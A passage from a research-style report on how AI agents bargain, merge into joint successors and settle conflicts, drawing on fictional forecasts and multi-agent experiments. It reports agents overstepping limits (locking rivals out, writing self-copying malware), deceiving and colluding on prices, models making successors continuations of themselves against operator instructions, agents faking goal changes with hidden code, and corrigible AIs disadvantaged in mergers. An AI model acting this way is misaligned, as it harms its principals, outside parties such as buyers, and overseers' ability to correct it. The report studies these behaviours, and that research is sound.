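Desai and colleagues tested a simple version in a grid world with two goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The second wanted goal 2 and believed moves failed 20 per cent of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Under the second party's beliefs, the chance of eight successes was about 17 per cent (0.8⁸). In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Because the first party had overconfidently considered this impossible, its weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

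The loser may also want to back out. Desai and colleagues estimated what each party would expect from the agent at every step. The second party's expected reward held up until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. A party in that position is tempted to stop cooperating, so the agreement lasts only if that party can't take its resources back. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other's disagreement.

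Critch and Russell wanted to make joint ownership more attractive to countries that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems and neglect safety. Letting the weights change helps because each side expects better terms based on its own forecast. The parties must still bargain over the starting weights.

### Systems without a utility function

All of this assumes that each party has a utility function to put into the sum. Current AI systems are neural networks whose goals, if they have any, are spread across the network. Earlier sections described evidence that language models' choices fit a ranking only roughly and that the models may not work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Averaging two such rankings might produce a successor that serves neither party.

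Future systems might have goals that are easier to separate from the rest of the program, and the ability to merge would give developers or AIs a reason to build them that way. Agents could also agree on a successor without first writing down everything they want. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes an AI that has conflicting drives and can't tell which are its real goals. It postpones the question and gives its successor the single task of making the world safe for the older AI.

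Two agents could do something similar by building a successor that protects them both and divides resources between them. They would then bargain over measurable shares of computing power instead of weights on utilities, which they can't measure. However, they would lose some of the gains from a true merger, because each would still spend its share on its own aims.

### Checking what the successor wants

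Dai's claim that AIs need to verify a merger only once assumes that they can tell what goal they have built. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, suggests that even one check might be slow and disruptive. Three AIs agree to divide the resources of space 50:25:25 and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Consensus-1 has to run on special chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments also shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because less disruptive ways of checking for forbidden AI training aren't ready yet. Even then, the three AIs are only "fairly certain" that Consensus-1 will honour their agreement.

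The shares in the scenario also reflect ordinary bargaining power. Two of the AIs ask for more than their chances in a war would justify, and they get it because the third is more averse to destruction and risk. A story can't show that events would go this way, but this one reveals a gap in the argument that AIs could merge easily. The parties must survive the period between agreeing on a successor and trusting it, when they still need the monitoring and threats that the merger should make unnecessary.

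### Changing a goal before the merger

An agent that expects its utility to go into a weighted sum has reason to misstate it. A common scale prevents the simplest trick, multiplying every value by 3, but not others. Suppose there are two machines to allocate, and each agent scales its utilities so that getting both is worth 10. The institute values the first machine at 6 and the second at 4, while the retailer values them at 7 and 3. With equal weights, the successor gives the first machine to the retailer and the second to the institute. If the institute claims values of 8 and 2, it gets the first machine instead. Its true payoff rises from 4 to 6, and the retailer's falls from 7 to 3.

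Agents that inspect each other's code might catch false claims about what they want, but an agent can avoid this by really changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give the example of an agent that must divide $100 with another. If it rewrites itself so that getting less than $80 would be terrible for it, and the other agent can see this, the other will probably give it $80. If both agents rewrite themselves this way, they get nothing. Adopting a surrogate goal also changes an agent's values to influence others, but is meant to leave the agent's bargaining position unchanged rather than improve it.

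The parties might respond by basing the merger on the goals each had at some earlier date. They would then need trustworthy records of those goals, and an agent that foresaw the rule could change its goal before that date.

An agent could also fake the compromise. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might sincerely adopt the new goal but hide a program that later restores the old one. Its partners would have to search for such a program, and so would the agent itself, because it would no longer want to change back. These precautions reduce the gain from merging.

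Even a sincere merger can go badly for one of the agents that merge. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a goal that gives half the weight to each object. They then meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their compromise goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so both agree, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up voluntarily adopting the opposite of its original goal.

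The agent could have prevented this by requiring that any later change also be an improvement by its original goal. This requirement would have to be part of the deal, since it affects what the partner can expect from the merged agent.

### Successors that humans can correct

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) raises a problem for AI safety. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change them and their successors, but Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't, or with one that answers to different people.

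Suppose the retailer's staff can correct its agent at any time, but the institute's agent accepts no correction. If the staff can also rewrite the joint successor, they can cancel the compromise later, so the institute's agent has no reason to accept it. If they can't rewrite the successor, the retailer has given up the control that made its agent safe. Dai worries that corrigible AIs would be shut out of mergers and fall behind other AIs. A safety method meant to keep an AI competitive would therefore also have to preserve its ability to coordinate.

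The people in charge could negotiate over who may correct the successor as well as how much weight it gives each side's goals. They might let either side repair malfunctions but require both to approve any change of goal. Deciding what counts as a malfunction would be difficult. If either side could shut the successor down alone, each could threaten to return everyone to the disagreement point, but requiring both to agree wouldn't help a side that was the only one harmed by an error.

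Agents can also cooperate closely without merging. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude, one in Istanbul and one in Copenhagen, have different instructions and so possibly different goals. Each protects itself at first, then grants the other more permissions as it grows confident that the other shares its goals. In a corporation run by such agents, the agent that controls access would give broad powers only to agents whose goals closely match its own, and narrow tasks to the rest. This preserves human control better than a merger because people can withdraw permissions one at a time. It works best between agents whose goals conflicted little to begin with.

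### Writing the successor's specification

The form of this bargaining closest to current practice is negotiation over a document that describes what a model should value and how it should behave. Developers already write such documents and train models on them. Anthropic published one for Claude, called a constitution, in January 2026. Two organisations that wanted a joint model could trade one clause for another without putting numbers on their goals.

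*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models a mediator that proposes texts or positions to a group. In the simplest version, each agent has an ideal point and votes for any proposal that is closer to it than the status quo is. Suppose a clause in the scheduler's specification sets how many hours a job may run before another can interrupt it. The institute's ideal is 12 and the retailer's is 2. If the current rule is 16, both will vote for any number between 8 and 16. If the current rule is 6, no number can win both votes, because the institute wants a higher one and the retailer a lower one. The mediator would then have to bring in a second clause to trade against the first.

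*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language models to reach such compromises through conversations between two agents with opposed values, using 25 pairs of personas. One persona might want the cheapest option every time, while another cares only about speed. A separate model judges whether both agents have explicitly accepted the same plan, and approves once they have settled the main direction, even if they are still discussing minor details. This standard may be enough for everyday advice, but the details of a specification decide whose interests win in the cases that matter.

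*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of a model's constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, and recording positions the document didn't adopt. This could help two parties sign a text without pretending to agree on everything. The successor still has to act when a contested provision applies, so the parties also need a rule for those cases. The proposal has been tested only in simulations, which varied the share of bad actors and the share of committee seats held by well-meaning developers. Nobody has yet tested it over repeated rounds of real training.

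Signing a text also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Edelman and colleagues list as an open problem how to turn written norms into something AI systems can reason about and reliably follow. A party that controls the training could therefore gain more than it conceded in the text.

If AI agents do the drafting, they might favour themselves over their principals. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models influence over how a successor would be built. The base models handed the successor to the operator in 96 per cent of cases and made it a continuation of themselves in the other 4 per cent. The results changed for variants trained to identify with something specific, such as their weights, goal or model family. When these variants chose the mix of self-conceptions in a successor's training data, they raised their own group's share to half in 67 to 88 per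 cent of responses. If the successor could carry on what a variant identified with, the variant made it a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instruction.

These experiments show that training can give a model a stake in its successor, but they included no rival agent, so they don't show what two such models would agree on. In *AI 2027*, the people involved believe that a joint successor will serve both the United States and China, but its real goal is a compromise between the two AIs that designed it.

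### How cheap would coordination be?

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about why cooperation usually fails. A joint successor could solve the problem if the main obstacle is that parties can't enforce their deals. But if they mainly struggle to agree on terms, creating a successor only replaces a dispute over shares with one over how to weight and scale their goals. That dispute may be even harder to settle, because the parties can't renegotiate after handing everything over.

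Dai's 2008 posts support both views. The first explains how a merger could save the resources spent on enforcement, and the second shows rational AIs refusing to merge. The argument that enforcement would be easy seems stronger than the argument that agreement would be. Dai's 2019 sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes a route that needs no explicit utility functions, in which many copies of one AI, all loyal to one person, run large parts of the economy. The copies would have little to bargain over, but two groups of copies with different owners would still face the original problem.

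People who expect AIs to coordinate easily predict that damaging conflict among them will become rare as they get better at inspecting and building one another. They also expect separate AIs to combine into a few large blocs, or only one, and to have little use for law among themselves. That would undermine the economist Robin Hanson's hope that the laws that keep peace between AIs would also protect people's property. On this view, those who can't join a merger are most at risk, including people and the AIs that remain under their control.

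Skeptics of joint successors expect AIs to keep bargaining as separate agents, and to merge mainly when their goals are already similar or the same developer built them. They predict that talks between unlike agents will often fail over how to weight each side's goals at the start, how to put those goals on a common scale, and who may make corrections, especially just before a handover that neither side can reverse. If the parties keep some power of their own, a joint successor should be most likely to break down after events prove one party wrong and shift its weight to the other.

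## Truces between agents and the authority to make them

A joint successor would end the dispute between two agents, but most agents that get in each other's way can't build one. They have to settle their disputes using the access and instructions they already have. To test whether agents can do this, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three agents contradictory instructions and observed them for four hours, as described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

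### Three agents and one backend

Three copies of the same Claude model each had a computer, and a fourth machine held the backend of a web application (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. The researchers told each copy to move the backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no copy knew about the others. The researchers based the scenario on behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use, and ran 120 episodes with each model.

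All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents shut down their rivals' programs, locked rivals out of the machine, and disguised their own code as a rival's work or as routine maintenance. Some wrote malware that copied itself.

Anthropic classified each episode by how it ended.

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down together.
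- Unsettled: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

The truce rate doesn't reflect much of what happened earlier in an episode. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving anything, and in some episodes later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, since they can also use force sooner.

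### Why they fought and how they stopped

Only one language could replace Python on the server, so at most one agent could get the language its principal had requested. Whether giving way made sense depended on how literally an agent read its instructions. Suppose a working backend in the requested language is worth 10 to the agent's principal, and a broken one is worth nothing. A working backend in another language is also worth nothing on a literal reading, but it is worth 6 on a broader reading, because the principal still has working software. Suppose also that a fight leaves the backend broken 40 per cent of the time and otherwise gives each agent an equal chance of winning.

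| What the agent does | Value on a literal reading | Value on a broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fights on | 2 | 4.4 |
| Lets another language win | 0 | 6 |
| Accepts a draw with equal chances | 3.3 | 7.3 |

An agent that reads its instructions literally would rather fight than concede, but a broader reading would reverse that preference. Anthropic similarly says that an agent told to buy shoes should understand that the buyer also cares about size and budget.

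Both kinds of agent prefer a random draw with equal odds to a fight. Asking a human to decide can serve as that draw when no agent knows which language the human will choose. The agents asked for human help in many of the truces.

At least one agent explicitly considered what would happen without an agreement. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access and called this very aggressive, but weighed it against an endless war that would leave the live service unusable. It had correctly identified the disagreement point but used it as an argument for force, though the same facts could have supported an offer to talk.

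The agents' beliefs about one another made such an offer less likely. A saboteur wants your work to fail, so you may have nothing to offer it. But a colleague with conflicting instructions also loses if the server becomes unusable, so you can both gain from a settlement. Once the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, they could see that a settlement was possible.

An agent had little reason to hide its private instructions, unlike the losses it would suffer from fighting. The server also held evidence of what those instructions were. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that its rival is a saboteur and then finds a complete, working backend in Rust. If a colleague is ten times as likely as a saboteur to have built this, the agent's confidence should fall to about 29 per cent. If it then finds a disguised program that a saboteur is five times as likely as a colleague to have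 left, its confidence should rise to 67 per cent. Sabotage can therefore offset evidence that could have ended the conflict.

In many successful episodes, the agents apologised in files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code, and explained the conflict. An apology requires no sacrifice, so a hostile agent could send one too. Removing the malicious code is more convincing because the agent gives up an advantage and the others can check that the code is gone.

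The reversed lockouts are harder to explain with the models in earlier sections. In Fearon's account of war, a party that has become dominant has no reason to share its gains. An agent that restores access after winning must give weight to something besides its literal instruction, such as its rivals' work or the wishes of the people in charge.

### What the design leaves open

The researchers built the contradiction into the task, so the results don't show how often agents will encounter one. Agents that have room to work separately can avoid bargaining. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. In the largest groups, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but few entered the shared version, and many conflicted with one another. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of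 their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

Agents can also do well when they depend little on one another. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and gave them a forum where they could coordinate. Agents using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while independent agents, which worked less and searched narrower areas, found 21. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common. The coordinating agents chose where to look and developed specialities, and one agent's mistake didn't undo another's work.

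In the backend experiment, all three agents were also copies of one model. Anthropic found that copies behave much alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Such similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, even though each agent could reason that the others would do as it did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

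A 98 per cent truce rate among copies of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of how it would deal with another developer's agent. A shared willingness to apologise may be enough to end a fight between copies, but a different model might treat an apology as a sign of weakness. All the results also come from one laboratory testing its own models. The agents had enough control over the server to lock each other out, and with less access they might have had to negotiate sooner.

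### Settling a dispute by tournament

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test how well the application performed in each language and let the winner take over the codebase. Much like the simulated wars discussed earlier, this replaced a destructive contest with one that did little damage.

The test was less neutral than it looked. In one episode, the agent working in Rust reasoned that its language would probably win a measured comparison, and that proposing one was self-serving but still principled. It looked for measures that would favour Rust and be acceptable to the others, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, gracefully gave up the codebase, and abandoned what their users had asked for.

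Suppose Rust had an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other two had 10 per cent each. Using the values in the table, the test is worth 9.2 to the Rust agent and 6.4 to each of the others on the broader reading. The others would do better with an equal draw, but they still prefer the test to a fight. On the literal reading, the test is worth only 1 to each of them, less than the 2 they could expect from fighting. Agents that accept such a test must see some value in a rival's success or misjudge their own chances.

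The test would have been fairer if each agent had named a measure and one of these had been drawn at random. If each agent had an 80 per cent chance of winning on its own measure and a 10 per cent chance on each of the others, every agent would have a one-in-three chance overall.

Anthropic calls the arrangement a self-negotiated commitment device. No outside authority enforced the result, so the arrangement seems to have depended only on the agents' willingness to keep their word. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect the loser of a coin toss or a simulated war to reopen the dispute, but the losing agents here did not. That is encouraging, though an agent less committed to keeping its promises could enter the tournament, keep the codebase if it won and resume the fight if it lost.

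### When may an agent concede?

The losers' good behaviour creates a different problem, because the agents made a binding choice that their users had never authorised them to make. The losers' users had asked for Go and TypeScript, not for the fastest backend. A company might want TypeScript because its staff can't maintain anything else, and a speed test wouldn't show that.

Pausing a task is easier to justify than abandoning it, because an agent that stops, explains the conflict and waits leaves its user free to insist on the original request. An agent also needs no permission to stop sabotaging its rivals, since nobody authorised the sabotage. A sensible default would let an agent pause or change its methods by itself, but require it to ask before permanently giving up what its principal requested.

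Asking the principal about everything would defeat the purpose of delegation. Suppose an agent has probability q of misjudging what its principal would accept, a mistake causes a loss of L, and asking causes a loss of c. The agent should ask when qL is greater than c. The loss c includes the principal's time and any harm done while the agent waits.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives a rough idea of q. Employees each had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading and then sent an agent to trade a book for them. The agent's ranking of the books agreed with the employee's own on 61 per cent of pairs, so it was wrong on 39 per cent. If asking a question is a loss of 1 and getting the wrong book is a loss of 2, the agent shouldn't ask, because its expected loss from not asking is only 0.78. If the wrong book is a loss of 10, the expected loss is 3.9 and it should ask. The market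 fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and much less because they traded badly.

In an earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that the agents sought no approval while negotiating. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees were enthusiastic. Letting agents make deals without approval seems reasonable when so little is at stake.

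The employees' satisfaction is weak evidence that the agents used this authority well. Some employees had an agent running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.5, and got worse deals without noticing. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Opus agents sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, but the two groups gave their deals almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7.

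A principal can also authorise concessions in advance. In the book experiment, half the agents were instructed to be ruthless. The other half also had to try to make sure everyone got a book, and these agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Clubic reports that ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12. Being considerate therefore lowered an agent's score only slightly, at least in bargaining over books.

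### Signed mandates

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit's summary of that report, Anthropic is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company is also considering how often agents should ask for guidance, and whether they should carry digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions, the user's goals and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

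Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares the signed document to a power of attorney, and Clubic compares it to the mandate in the French Civil Code. Under French law, a person who acts for someone else may not act outside the mandate's terms. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the comparison doesn't determine who would be liable if the agent exceeded its terms.

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes four increasing degrees of delegation. At the first, the agent prepares a decision and a person confirms it. At the second, the agent handles routine matters within limits, such as renewing a subscription. At the third, it can book, buy or sign on someone's behalf if others can verify its authority. A European digital identity wallet could carry proof of that authority, including spending caps, permitted actions and an expiry date. At the fourth,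 the agent carries out a chain of transactions across several services and needs tighter safeguards, such as a budget and a way to shut it down.

A signed mandate might have shortened the fight over the backend. If each agent had carried one specifying which language it had to use, the others could have seen at once that their instructions conflicted. An unsupported claim from an unfamiliar agent might not have made that clear. The mandate could also have barred each agent from touching the others' accounts and named someone to contact if the order proved impossible.

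Disclosing too much in the mandate would hurt the principal. Suppose a used car's owner would accept $6,000 and the buyer would pay $8,000. If the seller's mandate states the $6,000 minimum and the buyer's agent can read it, that agent will offer $6,000. The mandate should therefore prove that the seller's agent may sell the car but keep the lowest price secret.

A visible limit can also be a bargaining tactic. The owner could sign a mandate that forbids any sale below $7,500, which makes the demand a credible commitment. If the buyer signs one that forbids paying more than $6,500, the agents cannot agree, and the parties lose a possible joint gain of $2,000. A clause that sends both agents back to their principals when this happens would help, but each principal might then start with a more extreme limit, knowing that it can be changed.

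A signature doesn't show whether an agent understood its client. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human brokers, who in the United States must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. Agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they understood the person they represent.

### How suspicious should an agent be?

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is also considering how agents can judge other AI systems' reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious. Trusting too easily is a risk too. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, studied more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One agent hid instructions in its messages to make its opponent reveal private information.

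In one of two tests of trust, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

In the other test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose the better option, but groups using Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

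Making agents more suspicious might help them catch the lying scout, but it could also lead a group to ignore the one member with the decisive fact. The backend agents were too suspicious and mistook conflicting work for sabotage. An agent needs to adjust its trust to the source and the evidence, and a signed mandate helps by giving it something to check.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

An agreement can benefit every agent that signs it and harm everyone else. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, competed on price to sell identical goods that cost each of them 10. Economists call this a Bertrand game, and the sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

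When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", which is sound bargaining theory if only the sellers are considered. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

That agreement makes everybody better off only if we leave out the buyers, who pay the higher price. Suppose four sellers face 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to 20 for one item. If competition drives the price down to 10, the sellers make no profit. With a minimum price of 15, each seller makes a profit of 125, and the buyers together pay 500 more.

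After the private channel was removed, the agents still colluded by matching prices to the penny through a public list of offers. In July 2026, France's competition authority reported that several companies had told it agents might collude if they negotiated prices with one another.

Without a way to coordinate, though, agents can do serious damage to a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, much like the cluster the institute and the retailer share. The agents flooded it with up to 30 automated requests a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice. Such a forum could prevent these floods, but sellers could also use it to fix prices. Letting the people affected by an agreement read it and object would help to separate useful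 coordination from price-fixing.

Training also affects how agents treat their rivals. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

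Anderson warns that developers must prevent harmful collusion without making agents so attached to their own goals that they fight. The losers of the tournaments gave way peacefully, but agents that readily follow a group can also be dangerous. During a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction contributed to this deference.

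### Conflicts that no principal wanted

Each agent in the backend experiment was trying to follow its instructions, and nobody had asked for sabotage, yet the agents ended up in a conflict that a sensible user would have rejected in advance. Making agents faithful to their principals is therefore not enough to keep them out of such conflicts.

Faithful agents end up in a conflict their principals don't want only when two things go wrong. The agents lack an ability they need to settle, or misunderstand what their principals would want in a dispute, and they also fail to consult those principals in time. The older Claude models often failed in both ways. The Mythos models could settle, but often locked their rivals out first, and a principal who hears about a lockout afterwards can't prevent the damage.

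Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both saw total nuclear war as a catastrophe but still came close to it. Torges argues that even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had been superintelligent, they couldn't have guaranteed a peaceful outcome, because bargaining skill doesn't determine which of several acceptable agreements both sides should choose.

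Agents might also start with different beliefs. One agent could consider its threat credible while the other took it for a bluff, and both could have reasonable grounds. Torges suggests that such differences could come from random features of training and persist because agents rarely see enough of each other's behaviour to correct them. Clifton's list of causes did not clearly cover this kind of conflict.

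Torges draws a rough analogy with people who grew up in different societies. In ultimatum games, average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Some studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

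The progress from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 suggests that better models may solve much of the problem themselves. But copies of one model have the same training, so the experiment leaves out the differences that worry Torges most.

### Why developers might agree first

Torges argues that developers are in a better position to prevent these conflicts than their future systems will be, because developers know less about which bargaining standard favours them and so have less reason to hold out for one. An advanced system may know exactly which standard favours it and refuse to accept any other.

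Suppose two developers' systems must choose a standard. The first standard will give one system 60 points and the other 40, and the second will reverse these payoffs. If the systems choose different standards, both get nothing. When the payoffs are known, each system gets 20 points more from its preferred standard than from the other. But if a developer is only 55 per cent sure that the first standard favours its system, its expected payoff is 51 points from the first standard and 49 from the second. Insisting on the first would then gain it at most 2 points on average, while risking about 50 if the systems fail to agree.

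Human negotiators may also care more about avoiding disaster than about getting the best terms. Torges adds that people who don't know what the best deal looks like tend to look for one that everyone can accept. They may miss some gains, but they are less likely to get stuck fighting over them.

The argument that developers can agree on norms because they don't know who will benefit is probably weaker now. Anthropic's experiments suggest that stronger models get better deals, so a leading developer can already predict that it would gain from norms that allow hard bargaining. Developers know much less about how a particular rule would affect them in a future crisis, so emergency procedures are a more promising place to start.

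Developers could build one joint system or make separate systems compatible. Torges thinks a joint system would prevent more conflict, because its parts wouldn't have to bargain with one another, but it would be hard to govern. Compatible systems would be easier to arrange. Developers could train their agents on the same welfare function, give them the same guidelines for high-stakes disputes, or agree on a procedure for resolving such disputes. Once they had chosen compatible features, no developer would gain by switching alone, so the agreement would need little outside enforcement.

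Reaching such an agreement would be harder. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choice. In a close race, both may commit before they know what the other has chosen. Repeated releases give them more chances to adjust, but also a reason to hold out for better terms in the next round. Antitrust law may also limit what competitors can agree on. That limit has a purpose, since a joint rule against price wars between selling agents would be a cartel.

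Torges suggests requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones before release if they don't recognise the problem themselves. Later developers would then adapt their systems to earlier ones, although this might encourage a race to release first and set the terms. Joint training environments or tournaments between laboratories would avoid giving the first system that advantage. They would also show how an agent behaves when its rival in the codebase isn't a copy of itself.

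## Experiments on treaties and shared rules

Researchers already run tournaments that mix different developers' models, though mostly to study negotiation in general. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used more than 5,000 games and over 30 models to study what happens when one negotiator is more capable than another. The agents played three kinds of game, in which they divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together how to fund shared projects.

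The researchers measured a model's capability mainly by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also varied how much text a model could write to itself before replying, how many agents took part (up to ten), and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted.

### Bigger gains, less evenly shared

A negotiation can go well for the group but badly for one member, so it needs two scores. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis with the same title and much the same games, records each agent's utility and an "exploitation index", which compares what the agent got with a fair baseline.

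The baseline for items and treaties is the Nash solution, which gave the institute 5 and the retailer 2.5 on the shared cluster. Suppose a stronger agent wins seven of the ten blocks for the institute, so that the institute gets 7 and the retailer gets 1.5. The deal is efficient because no block is wasted, but the institute gets 2 more than its fair share.

For shared projects, the baseline is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to its benefit. If a backup generator costs 90 and is worth 100 to the institute and 50 to the retailer, they should pay 60 and 30. A retailer that agrees to pay 45 still gains 5, but it would have gained 20 at the fair price.

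Zhang and colleagues found that more capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker agents. Among models already available, play shifts from fair to exploitative as capability rises. A weaker agent can therefore end up with less when its opponent improves. For example, if two equal agents create a gain of 8 and share it evenly, each gets 4. If a stronger opponent raises the gain to 10 but keeps 65 per cent, the weaker agent gets 3.5. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) similarly reports that some frontier models consistently exploited weaker ones in games about prices and division.

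Treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. A plausible reason is that a treaty clause applies to everyone who signs. A stronger agent can keep an item for itself but not a clause, and it needs the weaker agent's consent to the whole package. This explanation is untested, and the thesis gives some reason to doubt that treaties protect weaker parties at all. The clearest signs of exploitation appeared in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while the budgeting game suffered more from poor coordination when money was short.

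Letting a weak negotiator reason for longer didn't reliably improve its results. Using a more capable model generally helped, but *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that this effect was not steady when interests conflicted strongly. Adding more parties didn't necessarily protect weaker agents either. In the thesis's early experiments with more than two agents, the stronger ones sometimes increased their advantage by forming coalitions or by steering the group towards an option that everyone expected the others to choose.

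### A fishing limit chosen by vote

For a rule on a shared resource to work, agents also have to follow it when they are tempted to break it. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, using language-model agents that fish in the same lake. The agents had no table of payoffs, so they had to learn the effects of overfishing from experience. Each round went as follows.

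1. Each agent chose how hard to fish. Its catch was proportional to its effort and to the number of fish left, and it had to eat a fixed amount.
2. It saw how a few others had behaved and fared, and could pay to punish one of them.
3. It proposed a rule in a short sentence, and all the agents voted. The winning sentence went to everyone for the next round.

The fish grow back fastest when the lake is half full. If the lake can hold 100 fish and 50 remain after the catch, 5 more appear in the "harsh" version of the game and 15 in the "rich" version. Ten agents could therefore each take half a fish per round in the harsh version and one and a half in the rich version. The researchers scored efficiency as the total catch divided by the largest catch the lake could sustain. They also counted the rounds until the stock collapsed or the first agent starved, up to a limit of 50.

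Some agents began with an altruistic principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh lake, altruistic groups built on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones. Groups built on smaller models collapsed early with either principle.

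In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit there, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds. The rules the groups adopted help explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 groups quickly adjusted their target for fishing effort and cautiously raised it after round 40, while GPT-4o groups left theirs almost unchanged.

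In the rich lake, the choice of model mattered much more than the starting principle. It accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival, compared with 2 per cent for the share of altruists. Models from the same developer also tended to form similar norms, which fits the earlier evidence that agents from one developer are more likely to share a standard of fairness.

The researchers removed parts of the game to find out what kept the groups going. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from their peers' results lasted about 16 rounds on average. Learning from peers alone raised the average to only 18, since an agent that copies the week's biggest catch may be copying an overfisher. Voting alone raised it to 27, and to 38 among groups that started out selfish. GPT-4o groups benefited much less from voting alone, lasting about 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two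 models tested.

The sentence that won the vote wasn't binding. An agent could vote for restraint and then overfish, and the others had to decide whether to punish it. The experiment therefore provides better evidence than most negotiation games about whether agents keep a rule. But it provides less evidence about bargaining, because all the agents needed the same amount of food. They might disagree about how cautious to be, but an equal limit for everyone had no obvious losers. Each group also apparently ran on a single model.

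### The same agents under different rules

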